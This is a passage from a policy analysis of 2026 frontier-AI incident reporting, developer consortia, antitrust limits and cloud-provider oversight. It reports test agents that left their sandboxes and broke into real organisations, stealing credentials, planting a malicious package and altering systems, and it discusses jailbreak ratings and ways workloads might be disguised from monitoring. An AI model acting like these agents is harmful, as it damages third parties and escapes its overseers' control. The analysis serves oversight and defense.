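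There is little public evidence that members use the channel. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks, which are reproducible ways around a model's safeguards. It gave no figures for how many reports members had filed or how quickly anyone had acted on them. By September 2026, the Forum's *Publications* page listed a June brief on securing AI agents but nothing on the summer's escaped tests.

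The channel does not seem to have carried a warning in July either. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company searched its own tests because of OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July, and mentions no private notice. A confidential warning might leave no public trace, but if Anthropic had received a useful one, it would be odd for it to wait until two days after the public disclosure to start searching.

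A dispute in June showed that the Forum's members also had no common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak was. Amazon researchers got around a safeguard on Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, and the US commerce secretary placed it and the related Mythos 5 under export controls. Anthropic disputed the severity of the flaw but had to disable both models worldwide overnight. It restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation. According to TechCentral, Anthropic said the negotiation had "no rules, protocol or playbook". Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Forum, and its agreement explicitly covers jailbreaks, though Amazon may not have used the channel.

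The Forum has since drafted one. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* sets out four scores, for how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it opens up, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. Drafting such a framework is work for a standards body, and the Forum has shown it can do some of that work. However, the framework rates ways of getting past a model's safeguards, so it would not help members classify an incident in which an agent left its test environment without anyone using a jailbreak.

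### From Hassabis's proposal to a Standards Authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier models, modeled on FINRA. The industry would fund it, the US government would back it, and independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before being offered in the United States. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the idea. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed with the direction but preferred a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models.

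The proposal is mainly about prevention, but it would also provide an orderly way to patch flaws found after release, which might have made the Fable 5 dispute less chaotic. It would have done less to prevent the escapes, because developers run many cyber tests internally before any outside body would see the model. A body that ran its own hacking tests would also need the kind of secure environment that several developers and a specialist contractor failed to provide.

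Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator, but a draft executive order later stalled. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on their own standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information reported that the three companies planned to proceed without government oversight and had provisionally named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

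The authority would set rules for pre-release tests and incident reports, and create a system for accrediting independent auditors. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that its enforcement powers are undecided. The fullest account of the plan, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the founders have not decided who may join, whether the authority will run tests itself, or how it would divide the work with the US government's testing centre. They do not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or the many developers of open models.

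The founders hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By early December no reliable report of a launch had appeared, and claims that it is already operating come from weak sources. Even after it launches, rules on how to report incidents will not by themselves establish who receives the reports. The authority could receive them itself or leave that to the Forum or a government, and this choice matters more for incident response than who becomes its chief executive.

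### The White House Accord and other pledges

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures concern how a company supervises itself and don't commit it to warn a rival, a victim or a foreign government. An auditor might later discover a company's failure to warn somebody, but that would not help the victim at the time.

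Federal officials began to address part of this within weeks. In October, the White House's new AI task force announced that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it assigned a defence official to design the reporting process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur during training. Under the planned process, laboratories will report to federal officials, so warning other developers will need a further step. An Axios article of 2 December, reprinted by Ya Libnan as *AI leaders beg* (2026), found no new laws and no real enforcement since Amodei's September call for slower development.

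In November, ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, made a more direct promise by joining six governments in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The companies agreed to provide early warnings and to shut down systems when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta have not signed and that nobody has yet explained how the signatories will enforce the commitments. A promise of early warning must also specify who receives the warning, by when, and what counts as an incident before anyone can tell whether a company has kept it.

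The design closest to the staged report comes from a different part of the industry, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organisations led by Nvidia. In August it proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* describes an exchange that would take confidential reports of incidents and near misses, notify affected organisations promptly, and have independent governance so that no single vendor could control its findings. The alliance announced the proposal as a draft, and the exchange will be of limited use unless the companies whose agents escape contribute their reports.

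### Tests that reached real companies

The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google are a harder case for a consortium than the attack on Hugging Face, because for months nobody knew there was anything to report. All three developers had worked with Irregular, which builds environments for testing models' hacking skills. These environments should have had no internet connection. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the Anthropic and Meta incidents to configuration errors, whereas OpenAI's agents had exploited a previously unknown flaw.

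| Developer | What its models did | When it happened | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Broke into three organisations | April at the earliest | 30 July |
| Meta | Broke into one company and changed its internal systems | By early August; exact date unclear | 5 August |
| Google | Broke into three companies | May | September |

Mann reported the changes to internal systems in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, relying on people familiar with the matter. The dates for Google come from a press report that Willison (2026) quotes.

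Anthropic has described its incidents in the most detail. It had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, so they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. One model extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. Another uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. A third model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

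Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open internet connection behind the April breach until late July, so a consortium would have had nothing to circulate in April. If someone had spotted the breach at once, a warning could have prevented Google's in May, and possibly Meta's, because a developer only had to check whether the test machines could reach the internet. To prevent the later breaches, a consortium would have needed a rule that members examine their test records promptly.

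Such a rule would be hard to satisfy with spot checks. Anthropic found the breaches in six of 141,006 test runs, and a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them. A warning helps because it tells staff what to look for. Once Anthropic knew to search for signs of internet access, it stopped its cyber tests on 23 July, the first day of the review, and identified all three incidents the next day.

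OpenAI could have prompted that search earlier. Anthropic identified its incidents three days after OpenAI's public disclosure. If OpenAI had shared the server takeover on 6 July and Anthropic had reacted as quickly, Anthropic would have found its incidents around 9 July, 15 days sooner. A private note about a server takeover might have seemed less urgent than news of a break-in, so 15 days is probably an upper estimate for a warning sent that day. The warning would have come too late to prevent Google's breaches in May, but the victims could have started repairs sooner. Anthropic first tried to notify its victims on 27 July, at least 88 days after the earliest breach, and the two it reached had noticed nothing.

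Any warning should also have gone to Irregular. Anthropic notified it on 27 July, three days after finding the incidents. A contractor that serves several developers can check all their test environments at once, provided its contracts allow it to use one client's report to protect the others. A consortium could require members to include that permission in their contracts.

The wording of a warning also affects what it prevents. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live US State Department website after a practice version of the form failed to load. According to Hoefer, the submissions were made in May and August, so some came after Anthropic had reviewed its cyber tests. A warning about any test that can reach real systems might prompt developers to check form-filling tests, which a warning about hacking exercises would not necessarily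 do.

### How a developers' consortium scores on the five tests

Developers have a mixed record of learning about incidents early. They hold the transcripts and can search them within days, as Anthropic did. But a consortium can share only what its members have noticed and understood, and in 2026 they repeatedly missed breaches or misjudged them. A consortium would improve early knowledge of incidents more if it required members to monitor tests and answer search requests.

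The Forum's coverage is better than its number of members might suggest. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all belong, so members account for all the escaped tests described here. xAI, a major US developer, is not a member, and neither are the leading Chinese developers. A consortium would also miss systems that no developer runs. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point to a demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local machines could power a self-spreading worm. If somebody released such a worm, the first evidence might come from a victim, and no member would have logs to search.

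Each developer can stop the models it runs, and Anthropic did so on the first day of its review. The Forum's agreement does not give it the power to stop its members' models, and the founders of the Standards Authority have not yet decided what it could do. A consortium needs this power little for a warning or a log search, but it matters a great deal if a member decides that its own incident is under control and others disagree.

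The Forum has shown some openness to new members. It grew from four companies to six, and it plans to try sharing information with other frontier developers. The Standards Authority faces more suspicion. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* quotes Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, who had recently accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

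A consortium does worst on giving developers a reason to act when acting could hurt them. Anthropic halted its tests and published its failures, but only after a rival had disclosed a worse one. No public evidence shows a developer privately reporting an embarrassing near miss to its competitors. The Forum's members-only channel does meet the condition under which developers benefited from joining in the worked example with seven developers, and its six members exceed the critical mass of four. But a member could still read every report and file none. The Forum could make this easier to notice by publishing how many reports each member files, although outsiders might mistake a high number for a sign of poor safety.

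## What a developers' consortium needs: lawful cooperation, enforcement and the firms that stay out

A developers' consortium has to establish what it can lawfully do, find a way to enforce its rules, and attract enough developers for the rules to matter. The obvious penalty for a member that reads reports but files none is expulsion, but competitors who agree to exclude another firm may be breaking antitrust law, which forbids agreements that restrict competition.

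### What competitors may agree on

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Agreements to fix prices or divide up a market are illegal per se, which means that companies cannot defend them by showing that they did no harm. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

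Under US antitrust law, a safety benefit does not by itself count as a benefit to competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that a society of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding because it said low bids would lead to dangerous structures, could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was unsafe. Courts might reject the same defense from AI developers who agreed among themselves to release models more slowly.

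The table ranks four things a consortium might do. The ranking is approximate, because legality depends on the terms of each agreement.

| Act | Legal risk | Reason | How to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing an incident report | Low | It resembles exchanging data on cyber threats, which US agencies already accept | Leave out prices, release dates and training plans |
| Agreeing a reporting standard | Low to moderate | A standard can raise smaller rivals' costs or influence how they design products | Draft it openly and limit it to reporting |
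| Excluding a non-member | Moderate, or high if firms need membership to compete | Rivals are denying another firm something useful | Publish the entry conditions, allow appeals, and send urgent warnings to outsiders |
| Agreeing to delay a release | High | It restricts output | Have a government order the delay, or leave each firm to decide alone |

Incident reports are the easiest case under antitrust law. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, said in a statement that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the statement covered technical material such as threat signatures and defensive measures, and that AI incident reports can resemble it. A warning also leaves each recipient free to choose its response.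 Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so it does not cover a decision a company makes alone, such as Anthropic's decision to stop its cyber tests in July.

A consortium that shares information could face an antitrust complaint if it excludes competitors. In 1945 the US Supreme Court ruled that the Associated Press had broken the Sherman Act with by-laws that let member newspapers block their competitors from joining. A small AI developer could make a similar complaint if a consortium turned it away and it could not run agents safely without the consortium's incident reports.

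An agreed delay is the hardest form of cooperation to defend under antitrust law. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) considers a scheme in which developers tell one another when a model fails a safety threshold and all pause until they have reduced the risk. He thinks this could be the most useful safety measure available, but that a court could readily treat it as a restriction of output. He argues more broadly that legal uncertainty deters even lawful cooperation. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public, and he suggests fear of regulators may have been the reason.

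#### The request for a waiver

The public dispute over antitrust is much more about agreements to slow AI development than about sharing incident reports. In September, Amodei (2026) called on developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, replied within days that when companies ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together, "all of my alarm bells go off". He fears that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing ones stop competing.

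In August, Ferguson had described competition among model developers as "pretty ferocious", and Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) notes that he cited near-weekly releases as evidence. A coordinated slowdown would reduce the competition he was praising. Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which also makes his suspicion easier to understand.

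Several people who know the law or the talks doubt that safety work needs an antitrust exemption. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, argues that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and saw no need for a waiver to do so. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

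They are probably right about incident reports. The Forum's members have exchanged safety information since 2025 without an exemption, and nothing public suggests that antitrust law stopped OpenAI from warning other developers on 6 July. Private lawsuits are a more serious worry. On 18 September four people who pay for AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) on behalf of a proposed class of subscribers. They claim that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly endorsing Amodei's essay, and that a slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, according to Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The claim may fail, since public agreement with an essay is weak evidence of a deal, but defending against it will still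 cost money.

#### The available remedies

The proposed remedies differ in how much protection they give:

- Agency guidance: the Justice Department and the FTC could replace their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. Guidance is the quickest remedy, but it describes only how the agencies will use their own discretion. A judge in a private lawsuit may find it persuasive without having to follow it.
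- A review letter: a consortium could describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask how it would apply the law. This takes more work, and the answer covers only that plan.
- A statutory safe harbour: Congress could extend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. The act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would amend it to allow pauses that respond to a defined danger, last a limited time and remain open to review. Congress could also copy the exemption it passed in 2015 for sharing cyber threat information.

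The staged incident report is well suited to a review letter because its contents and recipients are specific enough for officials to assess. The Justice Department seems open to such a request. In September it was reportedly considering new guidance, and Stanley Woodward, who heads its Antitrust Division, said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". The department seems not to have issued any guidance by early December. It would be better for a consortium to ask about reporting separately from any slowdown, so that suspicion of the slowdown does not delay the reports.

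The FTC's current inquiry could also discourage candid reports, because a company that writes a frank account of a near miss for its rivals creates a document that investigators may obtain. The inquiry concerns risks to consumers (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*) and does not examine cooperation between developers. In October the agency sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that they demand documents about security incidents and safeguards, and that eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws the day before. An antitrust waiver would not keep incident reports from investigators, so a safe harbour for those reports would also have to limit how agencies and plaintiffs can use them.

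### How to make members keep the rules

FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator that Hassabis took as his model, can enforce its rules because no brokerage firm may trade securities without belonging to it. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, describes how the system works. FINRA writes rules, examines its members and can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves the rules and currently requires a majority of independent directors on FINRA's board. Minor rule changes take effect at once, but the SEC can reverse them within 60 days. Larger changes often take a few months. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

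Thomas wants Congress to create a similar agency for AI, require the largest developers to join, and recognise the Frontier Model Forum as their self-regulator. If a developer released a model without completing the required tests, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the developer. Because Congress would have authorised the arrangement, members could agree on safety rules without antitrust liability. Careful developers would also lose less business to careless ones, because the same rules would bind them all.

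The obvious risk is that the industry will regulate itself in its own interest. In a scandal that broke in 1994, Nasdaq dealers appeared to avoid certain price quotes, which kept their profit margins wide, and the industry's self-regulator failed to stop them. The SEC then required public seats on the regulator's governing board. An AI self-regulator would have perhaps a dozen members, each with far more political influence than a typical broker. Thomas replies that a dozen companies are easier to watch than FINRA's 3,000, if the supervising agency is willing to intervene. That is a fair answer, but it depends on an agency that does not yet exist. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that the company proposing the slowdown is currently ahead.

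#### The nuclear industry's inspectors

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects and rates American nuclear plants, although no law compels their operators to join. The operators founded it in 1979, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Its teams, which include engineers from other operators, inspect each plant about every two years. INPO keeps the ratings confidential but shares them with the industry's chief executives, so a badly run company is embarrassed in front of its peers. The operators' mutual insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

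INPO has always worked alongside a government regulator that can close a plant. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO had already criticised the plant but had no power to close it. Peer inspection can find a problem early and put pressure on managers, but a company must also expect a harsher consequence, such as a forced shutdown, if it ignores that pressure.

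| Support | FINRA | INPO | AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for brokerage firms | Voluntary, but every American nuclear operator belongs | Voluntary, and some major developers stay out |
| Inspection | FINRA's own examiners | INPO staff and engineers from other operators | Outsiders whom the company invites |
| Cost of a bad result | Fines, suspension or a permanent bar | Pressure from peers and higher premiums | Mainly bad publicity |
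| Government behind it | The SEC approves the rules | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant | No dedicated regulator; officials have improvised with export controls |

AI developers also lack an advantage that nuclear operators had in 1979, when most American utilities sold electricity in separate territories and one company gained little from another's shutdown. The utilities also had reason to fear that another accident anywhere would turn the public against all of them. AI developers share some of that fear, but they sell similar products to the same customers, so a rival's pause can bring them business. An AI company would be right to worry about letting a competitor's engineers inspect its training systems, so outside inspectors are a better choice.

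Insurance could supply part of what developers lack, although probably not for the worst cases. Thomas notes that private nuclear insurers offer policies of only $500 million, less than the cover for a single commercial aircraft, and that the government provides a further tier above that. Cyber insurers struggled for years because companies' data were private and soon out of date. They have lately reduced losses mainly by insisting on basic precautions, such as prompt software updates. Even if nobody can yet price the risk of an AI catastrophe, an insurer could likewise require developers to prove that test machines have no internet connection. That check would have caught the open connection in Anthropic's tests.

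#### What outside evaluators could check

The worked example with seven developers gives a rough idea of how reliably a consortium would have to detect cheating. When all seven belong, each receives reports worth 6 units and bears costs of 2.5. A member that secretly stops monitoring and reporting saves the 2.5 units, but it loses the 6 units of reports if the others find out and expel it. If they find out with probability *q*, the cheating member can expect 6(1 − *q*) units, compared with 3.5 for an honest one. Cheating therefore leaves a member worse off only if *q* is above 2.5/6, or about 42%. A fine of 4 units on top of expulsion would lower that threshold to 25%, but a voluntary consortium may find fines hard to collect, and without them it would need the higher detection rate.

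Embedded evaluators, outside experts with lasting access to a company's systems similar to an employee's, could help with enforcement. Under Amodei's plan, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, they would check whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow, and report incidents. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would do likewise, according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators and that he now wants the law to require them.

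Evaluators would help a consortium most by comparing a company's internal alerts with the reports it has filed. An evaluator at OpenAI in early July could have asked why news of the server takeover had gone to JFrog and to no other developer. To protect trade secrets, the evaluator could tell the consortium only whether the member had filed everything it owed. This arrangement fits Ball's (2025) argument in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers need an intermediary because exchanging information directly could create antitrust problems.

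Evaluators could not read every case themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands in which agents exceeded acceptable limits, according to an Axios report that Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) summarises. Evaluators would have to test how the company sorts its alerts, for example by sampling those that staff had dismissed as minor. Even then they might misjudge the warning signs, as OpenAI's responders did.

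The evaluators' independence is the harder problem, because a company that invites them can also stop inviting them. Fladgate reports that Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, although most leading developers, including Anthropic, had offered such access for the past two years. METR has acknowledged that worry about losing access can also affect what evaluators write. A consortium could reduce this pressure by appointing and paying the evaluators itself, and by requiring members to get its consent before dismissing them. The evaluators would also need legal protection for what they learn. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC's inquiry extends to METR, and a company may hesitate to open its records to an evaluator who might have to hand them over.

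Two members can also bind each other by contract. OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a legally binding agreement to stress-test each other's commercial models. A court could enforce it, unlike the Paris Call or the White House Accord. But the proposed access covers only models already on sale, so the tests would reveal weak safeguards in a product but miss an agent escaping from an internal test.

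Ball proposes a reward for joining instead of a penalty. Developers that accept oversight by a government-approved private body would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, and would presumably lose that protection if they broke the rules. But the protection does not clearly cover harm from a developer's own tests, which caused most of the problems in 2026.

### Which absences would defeat the purpose

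Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, sees little need for industry-wide coordination, arguing that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. Even if he is right, those incentives give a company little reason to warn strangers or rivals. A company can also accept his view on pace and still exchange incident reports, as Meta has agreed to do through the Forum.

Aidan Gomez's charge that the leading American developers are forming a cartel is mainly about who makes the rules. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but The Straits Times quotes him as saying that the dispute is over "who writes them, who gets to participate". His company, Cohere, has itself promised early warnings under the Paris Call. Thomas thinks there is limited danger of incumbents shutting out rivals, because a frontier model already costs billions of dollars and compliance adds little. David Sacks,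 who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, disagrees. In the Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, he argues that Amodei's legislative plan imposes fixed costs that large developers can absorb, and that it cannot work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

Their disagreement depends on which duties the consortium imposes. A small company can easily file a one-page incident report, but hosting a permanent team of evaluators could cost it a great deal. A consortium could ask every member to report and only the largest to host evaluators. Giving smaller developers a vote on the definitions would answer Gomez better than admitting them after the founders had settled everything.

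Developers of open-weight models need different duties because they publish the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and anyone can then download and run the model. Ball points out that these developers often cannot monitor how people use the model or guarantee its safeguards, which users can remove. A duty to shut down a misbehaving model would therefore have little effect once copies had spread. Such a developer can still report incidents from its own tests and pass warnings to its users, so a consortium that left it out would lose those reports and gain nothing.

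The leading Chinese developers are the hardest to recruit. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks objected in August that a US regulator would handicap American companies because China "will not adopt the same constraints". Chinese companies also have little reason to disclose their failures to a consortium whose founders want to restrict them. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and end Chinese access to data centres abroad.

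Their absence would weaken a warning system, but American developers could still learn from one another's escapes. The damage would be much greater if OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta stayed out, because that company's failures would go unreported while its agents continued to reach other people's systems. SpaceXAI's absence leaves a similar gap, but it is easier to close because Elon Musk has proposed that competing developers test one another's models before release.

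An agreement to slow down is far more fragile. Amodei has suggested a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a new model to help build the next. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his estimate that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart or six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If one American company alone waited 90 days, it could lose its lead in one round. If only the American companies waited, a six-month lead over Chinese models would last two rounds and a twelve-month lead about four, assuming nothing else changed.

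Anthropic's own conduct is consistent with that arithmetic. It has voluntarily adopted a 14-day waiting period, much shorter than the one it wants the law to impose on everyone. By November Amodei was arguing that one company abandoning its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public, and that only a legal mandate could ensure that every company complied. His argument is strong for waiting periods and release delays, but incident reporting can start without a mandate, provided the largest developers take part and someone outside each company checks that it files its reports.

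## Cloud providers as a chokepoint: what they can see and stop

A developers' consortium needs an outside party to check that each member reports its incidents. Cloud providers are outside parties that already keep billing records of who uses which machines, and they can turn the machines off. They could therefore start a regime by monitoring and controlling the hardware that frontier systems run on. How far this would work depends on whether cloud computing is a chokepoint.

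### Three conditions for a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a position through which an activity must pass, so that whoever holds it can observe or stop the activity. The boarding gate at an airport is an everyday example. Every passenger has to go through it, a few airlines control it, and their staff can compare a passport with a list of names. A position has to meet three conditions to work like that gate:

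- Passage: the activity has no practical way around it.
- Few holders: a small number of organisations control it, so they can apply the same rules.
- Telling cases apart: the holder can distinguish the cases it should stop from the rest.

Access to chips is a good chokepoint for training frontier models. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) points out that such training takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, and nobody can acquire or run that many inconspicuously. Chips are also physical goods, so their owner can count them and withhold them. The owner keeps more control by renting them out than by selling them, because a cloud provider can end a customer's access at any stage, while a seller cannot take back a chip it has shipped abroad. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023)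 stresses this advantage of cloud access.

Running a model without a cloud provider is easier than training one without it, because anyone with a few suitable machines can run agents on an open-weight model. Some powerful models also take little computing power to train. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins better than people can. Training it took fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed. Some developers also own their data centres, so no outside provider handles their work.

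The condition of few holders is easier to meet. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) says that far fewer companies can host frontier AI than can run a bank. It uses this to answer the objection that a developer could avoid notice by splitting its training among providers. Suppose every provider reports any training run that uses more computing power than a limit set just above what the largest existing model needed. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing power as the last. To keep each share below the limit, a developer would have to spread the run over more than ten providers, all with enough chips, and make them work together efficiently. This is a good answer for a developer training the largest model yet, but it does not cover one that uses better methods to match existing capabilities with less computing power.

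Cloud providers are worst at distinguishing one kind of activity from another. A provider can tell a very large job from a small one, and usually training from other work, but it has little means of telling whether an agent is doing what its developer wants or breaking into somebody's servers.

### Four things a provider can do

Heim and colleagues describe four roles for a cloud provider. As a securer, it protects buildings, hardware and networks. As a record keeper, it stores information about customers and how they use its machines. As a verifier, it checks that information against what customers claim. As an enforcer, it limits or withdraws access. The paper is mainly about compliance with AI regulation, but the same roles apply to an incident.

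| Capacity | Before an incident | During it | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | Isolates each customer's machines and restricts who can reach stored models | Blocks attempts to copy a model or to spread to other customers' machines | Repairs weaknesses in its own systems and looks for other customers they exposed |
| Record keeper | Logs which customer used which machines, and when | Preserves logs that it would otherwise delete | Traces a machine or network address to a customer and gives investigators a timeline |
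| Verifier | Confirms who the customer is and what the machines are for | Checks whether activity fits the stated purpose, and whether a job that should have stopped really has | Checks that the customer has made the changes it promised |
| Enforcer | Refuses machines to a customer that lacks a required approval | Slows, isolates or stops the work | Withholds service until the customer meets agreed conditions |

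Record keeping is the most practical of these today. Providers already collect most of the data it requires to bill customers, maintain their machines and detect fraud. They can store the logs for months and open them only when a victim or an investigator asks. Verification takes more work and intrudes more on customers. Heim and colleagues think spot checks may be enough for less risky activities, with continuous monitoring for riskier ones.

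They are more cautious about security. They consider the usual protections good enough against opportunistic attackers if the customer also follows good practice, but almost certainly inadequate against well-resourced experts such as state-supported hacking groups. They wrote this in 2024 with human attackers in mind. Agents that can find and exploit unknown software flaws, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, probably belong in the same category as the experts, so a provider should not assume that its protections will contain a frontier model that tries to get out.

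### What a provider sees without reading customer data

A provider does not normally read a customer's code, training data or conversations with a model, and it generally promises not to. It can still learn a lot from the information it needs to run its business. The table follows Heim and colleagues, who interviewed providers and read their privacy policies.

| Information | Examples | What it can show | How easily a customer could disguise it |
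|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, payment details, internet addresses, login times | Who is renting the machines, and from where | Fairly easily, since a customer can fake much of it |
| Billing | Number and type of chips, hours of use | The most computing power the customer could have used | Hardly at all |
| Measurements of the data centre | Power use, traffic between machines | Which machines are working together, and often on what type of job | With effort, and at a cost in efficiency |
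| Measurements of the chips | How busy their processors and memory are | A closer estimate of the type and amount of work | With effort, and at a cost in efficiency |

Providers also measure how much data enters and leaves a group of machines, because they sometimes charge for it. None of this information shows which model is running, what instructions it has, or whether an agent has permission to enter the system it has reached. If an agent logs in to a company's database with a stolen password, the provider sees a customer's machine exchanging data with an address on the internet.

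#### Telling training from other work

Training has a recognisable pattern, in which thousands of chips work in step and exchange large amounts of data with one another but little with the internet. Inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests, needs constant internet traffic and places a less regular load on the machines. This difference affects how many servers a data centre can connect to the same power supply. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) cites a finding that inference leaves about 21% of headroom for extra servers, while training leaves only about 3% because its power peaks coincide.

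Software can learn to recognise these patterns. In one test that Heim and colleagues describe, it classified AI jobs of ten different designs with 95% accuracy. They point out that researchers usually ran the jobs for such tests themselves, under more uniform conditions than in a commercial data centre. They add that a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports 98.2% accuracy with about 3% false positives, without reading customer data, but worse results against the hardest attempts to disguise the work.

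A provider that checks many jobs will raise many false alarms even if its false positive rate is low. At a rate of 3%, it would wrongly flag 300 out of 10,000 ordinary jobs. It can avoid most of these false alarms by examining only the few customers with enough chips to train a large model.

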